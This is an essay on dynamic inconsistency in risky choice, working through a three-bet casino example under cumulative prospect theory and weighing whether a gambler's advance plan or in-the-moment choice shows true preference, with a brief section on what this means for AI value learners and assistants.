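# Whether a gambler's plan or a gambler's choice in the moment shows what they truly prefer

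## A gambler who plans to quit when losing and then plays on

People who gamble on a series of bets choose twice. Before the first bet, they plan when to stop, which economists call the ex ante choice. Later, after winning or losing some bets, they choose in the moment whether to follow the plan. They often depart from it in a consistent way. A typical gambler plans to leave after a small loss and keep playing through a winning streak, but then quits after small wins and chases losses. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) documented this pattern among a brokerage's clients and in experiments. Economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency. This makes it hard to know what the gambler values, or to act on the gambler's behalf, because the two choices suggest opposite preferences.

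In a simple example, a casino offers a gambler up to three bets on a fair coin, one after another. Each bet wins or loses 1 unit (say $10), and the gambler may leave after any of them. The average result is zero whatever the stopping rule. The gambler would refuse a single such bet but accepts the offer of three, planning to quit at the first loss and otherwise play all three. Once the first bet is settled, however, the gambler would leave after a win and keep playing after a loss. Either choice breaks the plan, although the gambler has learned nothing new about the odds and their tastes have not changed.

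### How cumulative prospect theory values a gamble

The best-known explanation comes from cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of risky choice, a person multiplies the utility of each possible level of wealth by its probability and adds up the products. Cumulative prospect theory replaces both the utilities and the probabilities in this sum.

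In place of the utility of wealth they put the value of gains and losses, which the person measures from a reference point. For a gambler, the natural reference point is the amount of money in hand on entering the casino. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss.

When the exponent α is below 1, people have diminishing sensitivity to both gains and losses, so the step from 10 to 20 matters more than the step from 110 to 120. This makes them cautious when choosing between gains and inclined to take risks when choosing between losses. When the multiplier λ is above 1, people show loss aversion, meaning that losing 1 hurts more than winning 1 pleases.

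In place of probabilities they put decision weights. These come from a weighting function,

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1 − P)^δ)^(1/δ),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the function returns the probability unchanged. Lower values of δ raise small probabilities and reduce moderate and large ones. The person does not apply w to each outcome separately, however. The weight of a gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. The weight of a loss is w of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w of the chance of doing strictly worse. This is the "cumulative" part of the theory, and it repairs a defect in the original prospect theory of 1979, which could rank one gamble above another that was at least as good in every respect. The value of the whole gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

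Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three hour-long sessions. The median student had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with δ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The sample was small and unusual, and individual answers were noisy, but 22 of the 25 showed the full pattern the theory implies, taking risks on small chances of gain and large chances of loss, and avoiding risks on large chances of gain and small chances of loss.

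The weights express how much a person cares about remote prizes, not how likely the person thinks they are. Barberis (2009) writes in *A Model of Casino Gambling* that the weights "do not represent erroneous beliefs". Someone who prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a sure $5 knows that the chance is exactly one in a thousand. With δ = 0.65, the formula gives that chance a weight of about 0.011, eleven times its size, which produces the preference. Telling this gambler the odds would correct nothing, because the gambler already knows them.

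### The three bets, worked through

The three-bet case is based on Barberis's casino model. At each point, the gambler decides by the cumulative prospect theory value of their total winnings or losses when they leave, and the reference point stays at the money they brought in. Barberis justifies this fixed reference point on the grounds that people ask a friend back from a casino how much they won that night, and rarely ask about single hands. The example uses α = 0.95, λ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, as in Barberis's main illustration, but has three bets instead of five so that readers can check everything by hand.

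With δ = 0.5, the weighting function simplifies to √P / (√P + √(1 − P))², so w(1/8) = 0.213, w(1/4) = 0.268 and w(1/2) = 0.354. The values are v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1.932, v(3) = 2.840 and v(−1) = −1.5. A single bet is worth 0.354 × 1 − 0.354 × 1.5 = −0.177, so the gambler refuses it.

The plan "quit at the first loss, otherwise play all three" has four possible results. The gambler loses at once half the time and leaves with −1. A win and then a loss, with probability 1/4, gives 0. Two wins and then a loss give +1, and three wins give +3, each with probability 1/8.

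| Result | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1/8 | w(1/8) = 0.213 | 2.840 | 0.604 |
| +1 | 1/8 | w(1/4) − w(1/8) = 0.055 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 1/4 | any | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1/2 | w(1/2) = 0.354 | −1.5 | −0.530 |
| Whole plan | | | | 0.129 |

The plan is worth more than staying out, which is worth 0, so the gambler goes in. It is also worth more than any other stopping rule. The next best rule, which differs only in playing the third bet after a win and a loss, is worth 0.100, and every rule that involves playing on after a first loss has a negative value. The gambler would want a sure gain of about 0.12 units to give up the plan.

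Now suppose the gambler wins the first bet. Quitting gives a certain +1, worth exactly 1. Continuing as planned gives +3 with probability 1/4, +1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2. That is worth 0.268 × 2.840 plus (0.354 − 0.268) × 1, or 0.846. The other ways of continuing are worth even less, so the gambler quits.

Suppose instead that the first bet loses. Leaving now means a certain −1, worth −1.5. The best way to continue is to bet again, stop if that bet loses too, and take the last bet if it wins, bringing the total back to 0. This gives −2 with probability 1/2, −1 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/4. The gain adds 0.268, and the losses of 2 and 1 subtract 1.025 and 0.166, for a total of −0.922 (from unrounded figures). This is better than −1.5, so the gambler plays on.

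This second plan fails as well. If the second bet also loses, the gambler is at −2 with one bet left. Stopping is worth −2.898 and betting is worth −2.476, so the gambler takes the last bet after all. If the second bet wins, the gambler is back at 0 with one fair bet left, and goes home because this gambler always refuses a single fair bet at 0. The final results are +1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4, −1 with probability 1/8 and −3 with probability 1/8. These are the planned results with every sign reversed, so the gambler who planned for a small chance of a large win and a cap on losses instead gets a small chance of a large loss and a cap on wins.

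Seen from the door, those results are worth 0.3536 − 0.9891, or −0.636. The gambler would have paid about 0.4 units to avoid them.

### Why the gambler changes course

Probability weighting causes the change of mind. The plan is attractive because the gambler overweights the small chance of winning all three bets, but this overweighting disappears as the chance grows. Before the first bet, the probability is 1/8 and its weight is 0.213, which is 1.7 times as large. After one win, the probability doubles to 1/4, but the weight rises only to 0.268. After two wins, the probability is 1/2 and the weight is 0.354, well below the probability.

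The change in the value of quitting matters even more. At the door, taking +1 after a first win is an even chance of +1, with a weight of 0.354. Once the gambler has won, the +1 is certain and has a weight of 1. The value of quitting has nearly tripled, while the value of carrying on has risen from 0.659 to 0.846. Likewise, quitting at −1 subtracts 0.530 from the plan's value at the door, but 1.5 once the gambler is down 1.

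With δ = 1, none of this could happen. Each probability after the first bet would be twice what it was before entering, so the value of every option on a given branch would double and their ranking would not change. The gambler would then want, before entering and at every later point, to quit after a win and play on after a loss. Entering with that plan is worth −0.220, so the gambler would stay out.

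The value function explains why the gambler stops after wins and continues after losses rather than the reverse, which the weights alone do not explain. It measures gains and losses from the money the gambler walked in with, so a gambler who is 1 unit up sees only gains and zero in the next bet, and a gambler who is 1 unit down sees only losses and zero. With one bet left after a win, stopping is worth 1 and betting is worth 2^α × w(1/2). The formula for w makes w(1/2) less than one half for every δ between 0 and 1, and 2^α is less than 2, so betting is always worth less than 1. After a loss, both values are negative, so betting always hurts less than stopping. Loss aversion multiplies both values by the same λ, so it does not affect the comparison.

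Heimer and colleagues, in the 2023 working-paper version of their study, attribute the direction mainly to diminishing sensitivity (α). In the three-bet case, α explains only part of it. With α set to 1, so that the value function has no curve, the gambler still quits after a win (quitting is worth 1, playing on 0.889) and still plays on after a loss (quitting is worth −1.5, playing on −0.959). The fixed zero point explains most of the direction here, and curvature adds to it. Curvature's share would be larger at the median student's α of 0.88, and larger still for people with more strongly curved values.

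The reference point can also move, and then the pattern disappears. Suppose the gambler measures gains and losses from the new total after each bet. After the first bet, won or lost, the gambler is in the same position as someone entering a casino that offers two bets. The best plan there is worth −0.013, so the gambler leaves either way. Heimer and colleagues note more generally that if the reference point resets after every bet, the theory gives no reason to behave differently after wins than after losses. They obtained a similar result for a theory that has probability weighting but no reference point. Under that theory, people may depart from their plans, but to the same extent after gains as after losses.

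Whether gamblers depart from their plans depends on the values of α, δ and λ. Barberis computed the behaviour of gamblers in a five-bet casino for 8,000 combinations of these values, and gamblers enter for 1,813 of them. For 1,021 of those, they plan loss-exit play, which means stopping after small losses and continuing after gains, but end up doing roughly the opposite, which is gain-exit play. For the other 792, they plan gain-exit play from the start and carry it out. Most of those 792 combinations lie far from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

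The median student does not enter a five-bet casino. Barberis shows that 26 bets are enough for this person to enter, because a longer series allows a larger and less likely win. The three-bet gambler would not enter a casino with only two bets, because entering requires 2^α × w(1/4) / w(1/2) to exceed λ, and the expression equals 1.464 while λ is 1.5. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* later confirmed Barberis's conclusions mathematically for much longer series and found that gamblers who do not foresee their change of mind often never stop at a loss.

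### Gamblers who see it coming and gamblers who do not

How the gambler responds depends on whether they foresee abandoning their plan. Barberis distinguishes three types of gambler, using a classification from research on people who put too much weight on immediate rewards.

The naive gambler does not foresee departing from the plan. In the three-bet case, this person accepts a gamble worth 0.129 and ends up with one worth −0.636. Barberis notes that naivety can take two forms. Some people do not realise that they will be tempted to depart from the plan, though they may learn this over many visits to the casino. Others expect the temptation but believe they will resist it, and they can go on believing this after many failures.

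The sophisticated gambler foresees that they will abandon the plan. With no way to enforce it, they reason backwards from the last bet and conclude that they will play on at −2 and stop at 0 or +1. The only casino visit they could actually carry out is worth −0.636, so they stay at home. In Barberis's five-bet casino, such people enter for just 753 of the 8,000 combinations, which Barberis suggests may partly explain why most Americans do not gamble in casinos. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) measures inconsistency by the distance between naive and sophisticated behaviour, and reports that this distance grows as probability weighting gets stronger.

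The committed gambler is a sophisticated gambler with a binding limit, a stopping rule set in advance that cannot be changed later. This gambler enters with the same plan as the naive gambler, carries it out, and gets the full 0.129. Barberis's example of such a limit is bringing a little cash and leaving the bank card at home. In the three-bet case, that is not quite enough. A gambler who brings 1 unit must leave after a first loss and, with nothing to prevent it, would also leave after a first win, so the evening shrinks to a single bet worth −0.177. The limit would also have to keep the gambler playing after a win. With more bets, Barberis finds that the conflict is much more severe among losses than among gains, which may be why the familiar limits all apply to losses.

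When the odds favour the house, foresight also affects how much money gamblers lose. In one market Barberis models, with $10 bets that win 46.5 per cent of the time, committed gamblers lose $1.43 on average and naive gamblers lose $2.57. The casino spends $2 serving each customer, so it loses money on the committed gamblers and makes it back from the naive ones, who stay longer than they planned.

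Barberis suspects that people also gamble simply because they enjoy it, and that this enjoyment plays at least as large a part in casinos as prospect theory does.

### Which choice to go by

An economist who wants to judge whether a limit on betting makes gamblers better off has to decide which of their choices counts as evidence of what is good for them. Designers of AI systems face the same decision when they build value learners, which infer what a person wants from the person's behaviour and statements. One standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, works back from what people do to the goals that would explain it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method assumes people act approximately optimally. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) relaxed that assumption by including naive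 and sophisticated planners, but their inconsistency came from the way people discount the future, not from risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compared a value learner based on expected utility with one based on cumulative prospect theory. The prospect theory learner inferred the goals of risk-sensitive users more accurately, since the expected utility learner tends to treat a person's attitude to uncertainty as a liking or dislike of the outcomes themselves. The comparison did not involve human subjects.

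An assistant is an AI system that acts or advises on a person's behalf. In a formal model called an assistance game, the person acts on a preference, the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives a version in which the preference may change from round to round. The assistant's purpose is to maximise the person's utility, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats as an assistant's defining feature.

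The three-bet gambler is a problem for both kinds of system, even with perfect measurement. Suppose the assistant knows this gambler's α, λ and δ exactly. With those values, the gambler prefers on entering the casino to quit after a loss, but after losing prefers to play on. The assistant still does not know whether to help the gambler leave or place the next bet.

The plan may show what the gambler truly prefers, because the gambler made it with every possible result in view and before any win or loss could affect the decision. The choice in the moment may show it instead, because the earlier bets are over and the person choosing is the one who now has to live with the result. Perhaps both count, in which case an observer may call one option better for the gambler only where the plan and the choice in the moment agree. Or perhaps neither does, because both depend on the point from which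 the gambler counts wins and losses and on how much weight a long shot gets, and the gambler might reject either on reflection.

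## The case for the plan, made at a distance from the bets

People usually defer to a later choice over an earlier one because the person has learned something in between. The three-bet gambler has learned nothing that matters, because a first loss was one of only two possible outcomes, and the gambler had considered it before going in and decided to leave if it happened. Someone who plays on after that loss overrules a decision they had already made about exactly that situation.

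The gambler also takes more into account at the door than later. There they compare whole strategies by all their possible final results and probabilities, so they weigh a small chance of +3 against an even chance of −1. After a loss, they compare only the results still within reach. By the ranking they made at the door, their later choices lower the value of the evening from 0.129 to −0.636.

The gambler is also calmer before any money has changed hands. Bernheim (2008) sets out the general form of this argument in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Someone choosing in advance is removed from the experience, so the choice does not trigger the psychological processes behind lapses of self-control. Bernheim also gives the reply that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. He finds neither position obviously superior, so a defense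 of the plan needs more than the gambler's calmness when making it.

### The long-run criterion

Economists who study impatience face a similar dispute, and many have settled it in favour of the distant view. In their standard model, a person at time t values the future as

U_t = u_t + β(d·u_{t+1} + d²·u_{t+2} + …),

where u is the pleasure or displeasure felt at each time, d is an ordinary discount factor, and β shrinks everything that is not happening now. If β is below 1, the person's preferences change as events come closer.

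O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* gives the example of someone who has four Saturdays to finish a piece of work and must miss the film on the Saturday they do it. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β at one half and d at 1, any future film counts for half its value. On the first Saturday, missing the film means losing 3, while missing next week's feels like losing 2.5, so the person waits. A week later the comparison is 5 against 4, and the week after that 8 against 6.5. A naive person puts the work off each time, expecting to do it the following Saturday, and ends up missing the best film.

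To judge such cases, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a period 0 in which the person has no decision to make and weighs all later periods equally, which amounts to setting β to 1. By this measure the first Saturday is clearly best, and the delay lowers the person's long-run utility by 10. They prefer this long-run criterion to the multiple-selves Pareto criterion, under which one option is better only if the person prefers it at every moment of choosing. Under that rule, a contrary preference at one moment can block a ranking that holds at nearly all the others. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, concede that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but they expect long-run utility to emerge as the "best single criterion" because the two approaches so often lead to the same conclusions.

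Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, support the long-run criterion with a more formal argument. Suppose an analyst treats the person at each moment as a separate self and combines the selves' preferences into one ranking. Each self gives extra weight only to its own present, so all selves but one agree on any trade-off between two neighbouring periods. The longer the life, the closer the dissenting self's influence comes to zero. For a large class of ways of combining the preferences, the result is therefore close to the long-run ranking.

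Some of this carries over to gambling. Like the person with the films, the naive gambler expects to carry out the next step of a plan and ends up with something they would have paid to avoid. A gambler at the casino door is also in a position like period 0, since nothing has happened to them yet.

But three bets that take a few minutes involve no discount factor. The gambler's inconsistency comes from probability weighting, and the equivalent of setting β to 1 is setting δ to 1, so that each probability counts at face value. This removes the inconsistency but does not justify the plan. The corrected gambler would stay out of the casino and, if already inside, would make the same choice as the gambler in the moment. The plan depends on overweighting the long shot, just as the person's delay depends on β. The person in period 0 has no present bias, whereas the gambler at the door overweights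 the chance of +3 more than at any later point.

The argument from numbers does not carry over either. Only two moments bear on whether to bet after a first loss, the gambler's arrival and the moment just after the loss, and the gambler's preferences differ between them. A longer series of bets adds more moments, but the chance of each final result changes from one moment to the next, and so does the weight the gambler gives it. There need not, therefore, be a large majority of selves who share one ranking.

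Even for impatience, we cannot tell from choices alone that present bias (β) is the error. Bernheim points out that the same behaviour fits both a person who irrationally overweights the present and a person who truly cares little about later periods but irrationally overweights the distant ones. The long-run criterion is right for the first person and wrong for the second. A defender of the gambler's plan faces the same problem and has less agreement among economists to rely on.

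### Cues that spoil the later choice

The plan would have a better claim to show what the gambler truly prefers if something went wrong in their head between arriving and placing the next bet. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that this happens in addiction. Their model has three premises: addicts often use a substance by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to environmental cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. According to an outline of the paper, *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), addictive substances disturb the brain's forecast of near-term pleasure, so that how much a person wants a drug no longer matches how much they like it. A cue can put the person in a "hot" mode, in which they consume regardless of their preferences.

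Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, an earlier version of the theory, contrast this with a "cold" mode, in which the person considers every option and consequence, including the risk that using today will bring on more hot episodes later. They cite figures showing that in 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent stopped for more than three months. Some addicts call a choice a mistake even while making it. Heroin-addicted soldiers returning from Vietnam relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because they had left the cues behind.

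If this is right, an analyst should infer what addicts want from their cold choices, which are mostly made in advance. The theory concerns substances, but Lewis (2011) extends one part of it to gambling, writing that dopamine-based craving peaks when drug, alcohol or gambling rewards become available. For people who crave the next bet, a limit set at home is better evidence of what they want than a decision made at the table.

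Barberis's casino model leaves out pathological gambling. It uses the same α, λ and δ for every choice, and the three-bet gambler reverses the plan without any craving. The cue theory also explains only half of the reversal. A gambler in a hot mode would keep betting whether ahead or behind, but the typical gambler goes home after a small win. Cues could therefore discredit the decision to chase losses, but not the decision to leave early.

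Bernheim sees most promise in setting aside choices that involve errors in processing factual information, a test that poses a problem for the plan. A gambler who plays on after one loss has made no error about the odds, but a naive gambler at the door wrongly expects to leave after a loss. That false forecast undermines their decision to go in, though it does not affect which strategy they would most like to see carried out. An analyst could reasonably respect the gambler's ranking of strategies and still give no weight to their decision to enter.

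### Winners who ought to keep betting

Anyone who treats the plan as authoritative has to apply it to winners too. After a first win, the gambler has a guaranteed $10, which they must risk on another bet under the plan. They would rather go home, and on this view going home is a mistake.

Departing from the plan loses the gambler 0.765, as valued on arrival. Playing on after a loss accounts for 0.459 of this, and leaving after a win accounts for the other 0.306, or two-fifths. An outsider who enforced the plan consistently would not only stop the gambler from betting after a loss but also prevent them from leaving after a win, which few people who favour limits on gambling would accept.

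A fair reply is that a gambler who leaves after a first win gives up the winning run they came for. They refuse single bets, so they would have stayed at home if they had planned to leave after the first bet, win or lose. Playing on after a win is the part of the plan that made the visit worthwhile.

A defender could instead claim that the plan has authority only over losses. That is closer to common sense, but the plan's own merits cannot justify it, because the gambler made both halves of the plan at the same moment, with equal calm and the same results in view. The reason for treating the halves differently would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the harm debts do or the evidence on craving.

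### Which plan counts

After losing once, the gambler in the three-bet example makes a second plan, a recovery plan that allows the last bet only if they are back to even. They break this plan too, although it has the features that favored the original. The gambler makes it before the bets it covers, and ranks the full range of results those bets can bring.

The table shows how much the gambler values three ways of acting after a first loss, both at the door and once that loss has happened. The door figures assume that the gambler keeps to the original plan after a first win.

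| After a first loss | Judged at the door | Judged one bet down |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, as in the original plan | 0.129 | −1.500 |
| Carry out the recovery plan | −0.139 | −0.922 |
| What the gambler really does | −0.330 | −1.270 |

Leaving is the best of the three options when judged before the first bet, but the worst after one loss, below even the broken recovery plan. The argument that departing from a plan makes the gambler worse off can therefore be made from either position, and from the later one it counts against the original plan.

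A gambler who can make more bets has more plans to choose from. Suppose a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median figures for loss aversion and probability weighting can make fair one-cent bets for as long as they like. They could plan to stop when they are 1 cent down or 19 cents up. They have a 5 per cent chance of reaching 19 cents first, which gets a weight of 0.132, and a 95 per cent chance of losing a cent, which gets a weight of 0.850. If value is proportional to money for such small sums, the plan is worth 0.132 × 19 − 2.25 × 0.850, or about 0.6 cents, so the gambler starts to play. Usually they are soon a cent down. Stopping is then worth −2.25, and a new plan to stop at 2 cents down or 18 up is worth about −1.46, so they play on.

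Ebert and Strack's *Until the Bitter End* proves a general version of this. If probability weighting is strong enough relative to loss aversion, then at any level of wealth and for any reference point, the gambler prefers some small gamble with a remote chance of a larger win to stopping. A naive gambler who can always construct such a gamble never chooses to stop. In a casino with the odds against them, they play until they are bankrupt, though at every point they intend to stop after losing a little more.

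The three-bet gambler escapes this because it takes several even bets to build a lopsided gamble, and near the end there are not enough left. Ebert and Strack replaced the even bets in Barberis's casino with bets that win once in 37 times, like a single number at roulette. A gambler with the preferences Tversky and Kahneman estimated then never stopped, however many rounds there were. Ebert and Strack themselves call such predictions unrealistic, and people do leave casinos. Their theorem is better as evidence against combining strong probability weighting with complete naivety than as a description of gamblers. It still exposes a weakness in the case for the plan, because in their model every decision to bet again is the first step of a new plan, and an analyst who defers to "the plan" has to say which one.

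He, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, reach a less extreme result for a casino with fixed $1 stakes and no closing time, where gamblers may also toss a coin to decide whether to stop. For most empirically relevant parameter values, the committed gambler leaves at a set loss, while there is no loss at which the naive gambler is certain to stop. They explain this by the changing weight of a large loss, which works like that of a long winning run. When the gambler enters the casino, a loss of $1,000 might have a one in a thousand chance, and the gambler overweights it heavily and plans a limit to rule it out. As losses mount, the large loss becomes more likely and the extra weight disappears, so the gambler may no longer want to stop on reaching the limit.

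In the same model, there may be no best plan, even before the gambling starts. With Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, this happens whenever α is greater than δ for gains, as it is for their median student, whose values are 0.88 and 0.61. The student could fix a loss at which to leave and a target for winnings, and the value of this strategy grows without limit as the target rises, so they would always prefer another plan to the one they chose. The gambler can still rank strategies before betting, and that ranking is enough to reject chasing losses in many cases, but it does not pick out one strategy to follow.

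The plan's defenders can still argue for the plan made at the door. A gambler who follows each new plan until the next one replaces it ends up with results they would not have chosen at any point, as the last row of the table shows. They do better by some standard of their own if they hold to one plan, and only the original is available before they have broken any. This is a good reason to hold to a single plan but a weaker reason to prefer the original, since a gambler who is one bet down could equally hold to the recovery plan from then on and be better off by their own standards.

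The original plan also has the wider scope. The gambler at the door considers every way the evening could go, including the winning run that a first loss rules out, while the recovery plan covers only what can still happen. But if a wider scope gives a plan more authority, then for someone who visits a casino every week, a plan for the whole year would override the plan for one evening, and a plan for a lifetime of gambling would override both. Hardly anyone has ever made a lifetime plan, so there would be no actual choice to defer to.

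A defender of the plan can answer that gamblers themselves treat the evening as a single unit. They count their winnings from the money they brought in, so the moment they enter the casino is special to them, whatever the analyst assumes. The gambler in Barberis's model counts this way, and most people who go to casinos may too. But the fixed starting point is also most of the reason the three-bet gambler leaves after a win and plays on after a loss.

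## The case that risks already taken still count

A gambler who has just lost the first bet on a coin toss had an even chance of winning it. The arguments for the plan so far assume that this chance stops mattering once the coin has landed, so they depend on some other reason to trust what the gambler preferred before starting over what the gambler prefers at the table. Some decision theorists hold that the chance still counts after the loss, and that a gambler who counts it has no reason to abandon the plan, whether calm or not.

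### Why looking only ahead produces reversals

The opposing principle is that bygones are bygones. At every point, a person should compare the things that can still happen and ignore whatever could have happened but did not. Economists call this separability or consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the moral theory of that name.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used this idea to defend expected utility theory. The argument uses decision trees, diagrams whose branches stand for choices and chance events and end in final results. Hammond required people to choose in any part of a tree as they would if that part were the whole, and to choose by the available results, whatever the tree's shape. He proved that anyone who does this obeys the independence axiom, which says that if they prefer one gamble to another, they still prefer it after mixing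 both, in the same proportion, with a third. If their preferences are also continuous, they maximise expected utility. The three-bet gambler breaks the axiom because decision weights do not shrink in proportion to probabilities.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts an example of Raiffa's in which breaking the axiom leads to a reversal. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and a person will draw one at nine o'clock. An orange ball pays nothing. A white ball lets them choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a 1 in 11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 they have to say which they would take. At that point, the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people prefer the second, so they plan to gamble. If they then draw a white ball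 and look only ahead, the orange balls no longer matter, and anyone who now prefers the certain million takes it and breaks the plan.

People who would still gamble at that point have the same problem if an orange ball pays $1 million instead of nothing. At 8.55, one option is then a certain $1 million and the other carries a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and most people plan to take the certainty. After a white ball they face the same two options as with the first urn, so those who like the gamble break their plan. Someone with the common preferences at 8.55 will therefore reverse with one urn or the other, whatever they prefer at 9.05.

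The argument uses three principles: people judge a gamble by the overall probabilities of its final results, however many stages it has; they consider only what can still happen; and they carry out their plans. Lotito shows that anyone who follows all three must obey the independence axiom, so a gambler with prospect theory preferences has to give up at least one.

| Gambler | Principle given up | What they do in the three-bet casino | Value at the door |
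|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Carrying out plans | Enter and reverse the plan | −0.636 |
| Sophisticated | Judging by overall probabilities | Stay at home | 0 |
| Counts past risks | Looking only ahead | Enter and keep the plan | 0.129 |

The sophisticated gambler's sacrifice is the least obvious. They would buy a ticket that offered the plan's four results with the same probabilities, but they refuse to enter a casino where following the plan would give them the same chances, because they know they would not follow it. Karni and Safra (1990), in *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules*, applied this kind of foresight to deciding when to stop.

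### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that people whose preferences break the independence axiom should consider the risks they have already taken as well as those ahead. For them, how much one possible result matters depends on the others, so deleting a branch of the decision tree changes the value of what remains. A risk that did not materialize is used up, or "borne", but it is not "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

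To apply this after a first loss, the gambler can write out the whole evening as it looked when they arrived, keeping the winning branch at its original probabilities and changing only what they do on the losing branch. This restores their original ranking, in which leaving after a loss scores 0.129 and the recovery plan scores −0.139, so they leave. After a first win, the same procedure leads them to keep betting, as they planned.

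A gambler who plays on after losing $10 still includes that loss in the total by which they judge every result, but they leave out the even chance they had of winning. Without that chance in the calculation, the loss becomes a certainty and weighs far more than it did before they started gambling.

In this example, the advice doesn't depend on what the gambler would have done after a win, which nobody will ever observe. Even if they would have broken the plan and gone home with +1, leaving after a loss makes the whole gamble worth −0.177, while the best way of playing on makes it worth −0.423.

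Counting past risks also prevents some of the replanning that was a problem for the case for the plan. After losing a cent, the one-cent gambler preferred a new plan to stop at 2 cents down or 18 up. If the original 5 per cent chance of 19 cents still counts, the new plan is worth −0.06 and leaving is worth 0.59, so leaving is better. But Machina's rule holds people to a plan only if they had a best one to begin with, and this gambler had none. A long enough shot still tempts them. Stopping at 2 cents down or 999 up would raise the value of the whole gamble, including the risks already taken, to about 12 cents.

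A gambler who plays on after a loss may have different preferences from those the plan expressed, or may have the same preferences but apply them to only part of the evening. In the three-bet example α, λ, δ and the reference point never change, so Machina's account allows for the second description, and playing on is an error. That verdict holds only if the gambler's preferences concern the whole evening, which is an unproved assumption of the account. If the gambler cares only about what can still happen, the plan was just what they preferred earlier, and playing on is no mistake. We can't tell from a single bet after a loss which kind of gambler placed it.

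### Why should a bet that did not come off matter now?

Two gamblers are each $10 down with two bets left. One lost the money on the first coin, and the other paid it as an entrance fee. They have the same money, face the same coins and measure their results in the same way. Under Machina's rule, the first stops and the second keeps playing, because a fee carries no chance of winning. This distinction seems superstitious to anyone who thinks that choices should depend on what they can still affect.

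Machina answers with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one. Her daughter wins. Her son points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance. Most people think she is right, and her reason depends entirely on a risk already taken.

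The example does not apply easily to the casino. A treat given after a fair toss is arguably a different result from a treat given as a favour, and if we describe the results that way, the mother can consider only what lies ahead and still refuse. We can't describe the three-bet gambler's results in a similar way, because the gambler cares only about the final total and nobody owes them fairness.

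Risk-weighted expected utility, a more recent theory from philosophy, supports a more general reply. It holds that a rational person may care about how a gamble's results are spread as well as how good each one is. The spread is a feature of the whole gamble, not of any single branch. Someone who accepted an even chance of losing $10 for a small chance of winning $30 chose that whole spread, so judging the loss by itself afterwards means judging something they did not choose.

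If risks already taken still count, it is hard to say where the gamble begins. Under expected utility theory, a person can settle a small problem by itself, because the value of one part does not depend on the spread of the rest. Someone who cares about overall spread has to decide which risks to include, and last week's bets are also risks already taken. This problem is more basic than the question of which plan has authority, because the gambler cannot work out what to do without a starting point.

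### Keeping to a plan one would not choose afresh

McClennen defends following the plan even if the gambler no longer prefers it. In resolute choice, a person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where they would choose differently if the problem were new. After a first loss, the resolute gambler admits that the next bet looks better than leaving, but leaves anyway. Machina's gambler leaves because they want to. Lotito treats the two as the same kind of agent because they act alike, but they want different things after the loss, and only Machina's gambler would object if someone else placed the next bet for them.

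Philosophers disagree about whether resoluteness is rational or only useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and Gauthier hold that a rational person follows the way of deciding that serves them best overall, even when it requires an act that doesn't serve them best. The three-bet gambler fits this view well, since resoluteness gives them a better evening than foresight or naivety, judged by their preferences when they arrive.

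The same view has a consequence that many people find absurd. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon they gain nothing by drinking. McClennen and Gauthier say that someone who did well to form the plan should drink. The gambler who leaves after a loss is in a similar position. The plan attracted them because it offered a chance of a winning run, and they have now had that chance. By their present valuation, leaving makes them 0.578 worse off and brings no benefit.

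Bratman, another defender of planning, gives a different reason to stick to a plan. He argues that people should take seriously how they will see things when the plan is over, and normally avoid changes they will regret. This explains why someone should not accept $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in an electric current running through their body, since accepting repeatedly ends in agony. It gives the three-bet gambler much less reason to hold firm. After a first loss, the gambler who plays on ends the evening level half the time, down $10 a quarter of the time and down $30 a quarter of the time. Since leaving would have meant being down $10, half the time they will be glad they played on, and only a quarter of the time will they regret it.

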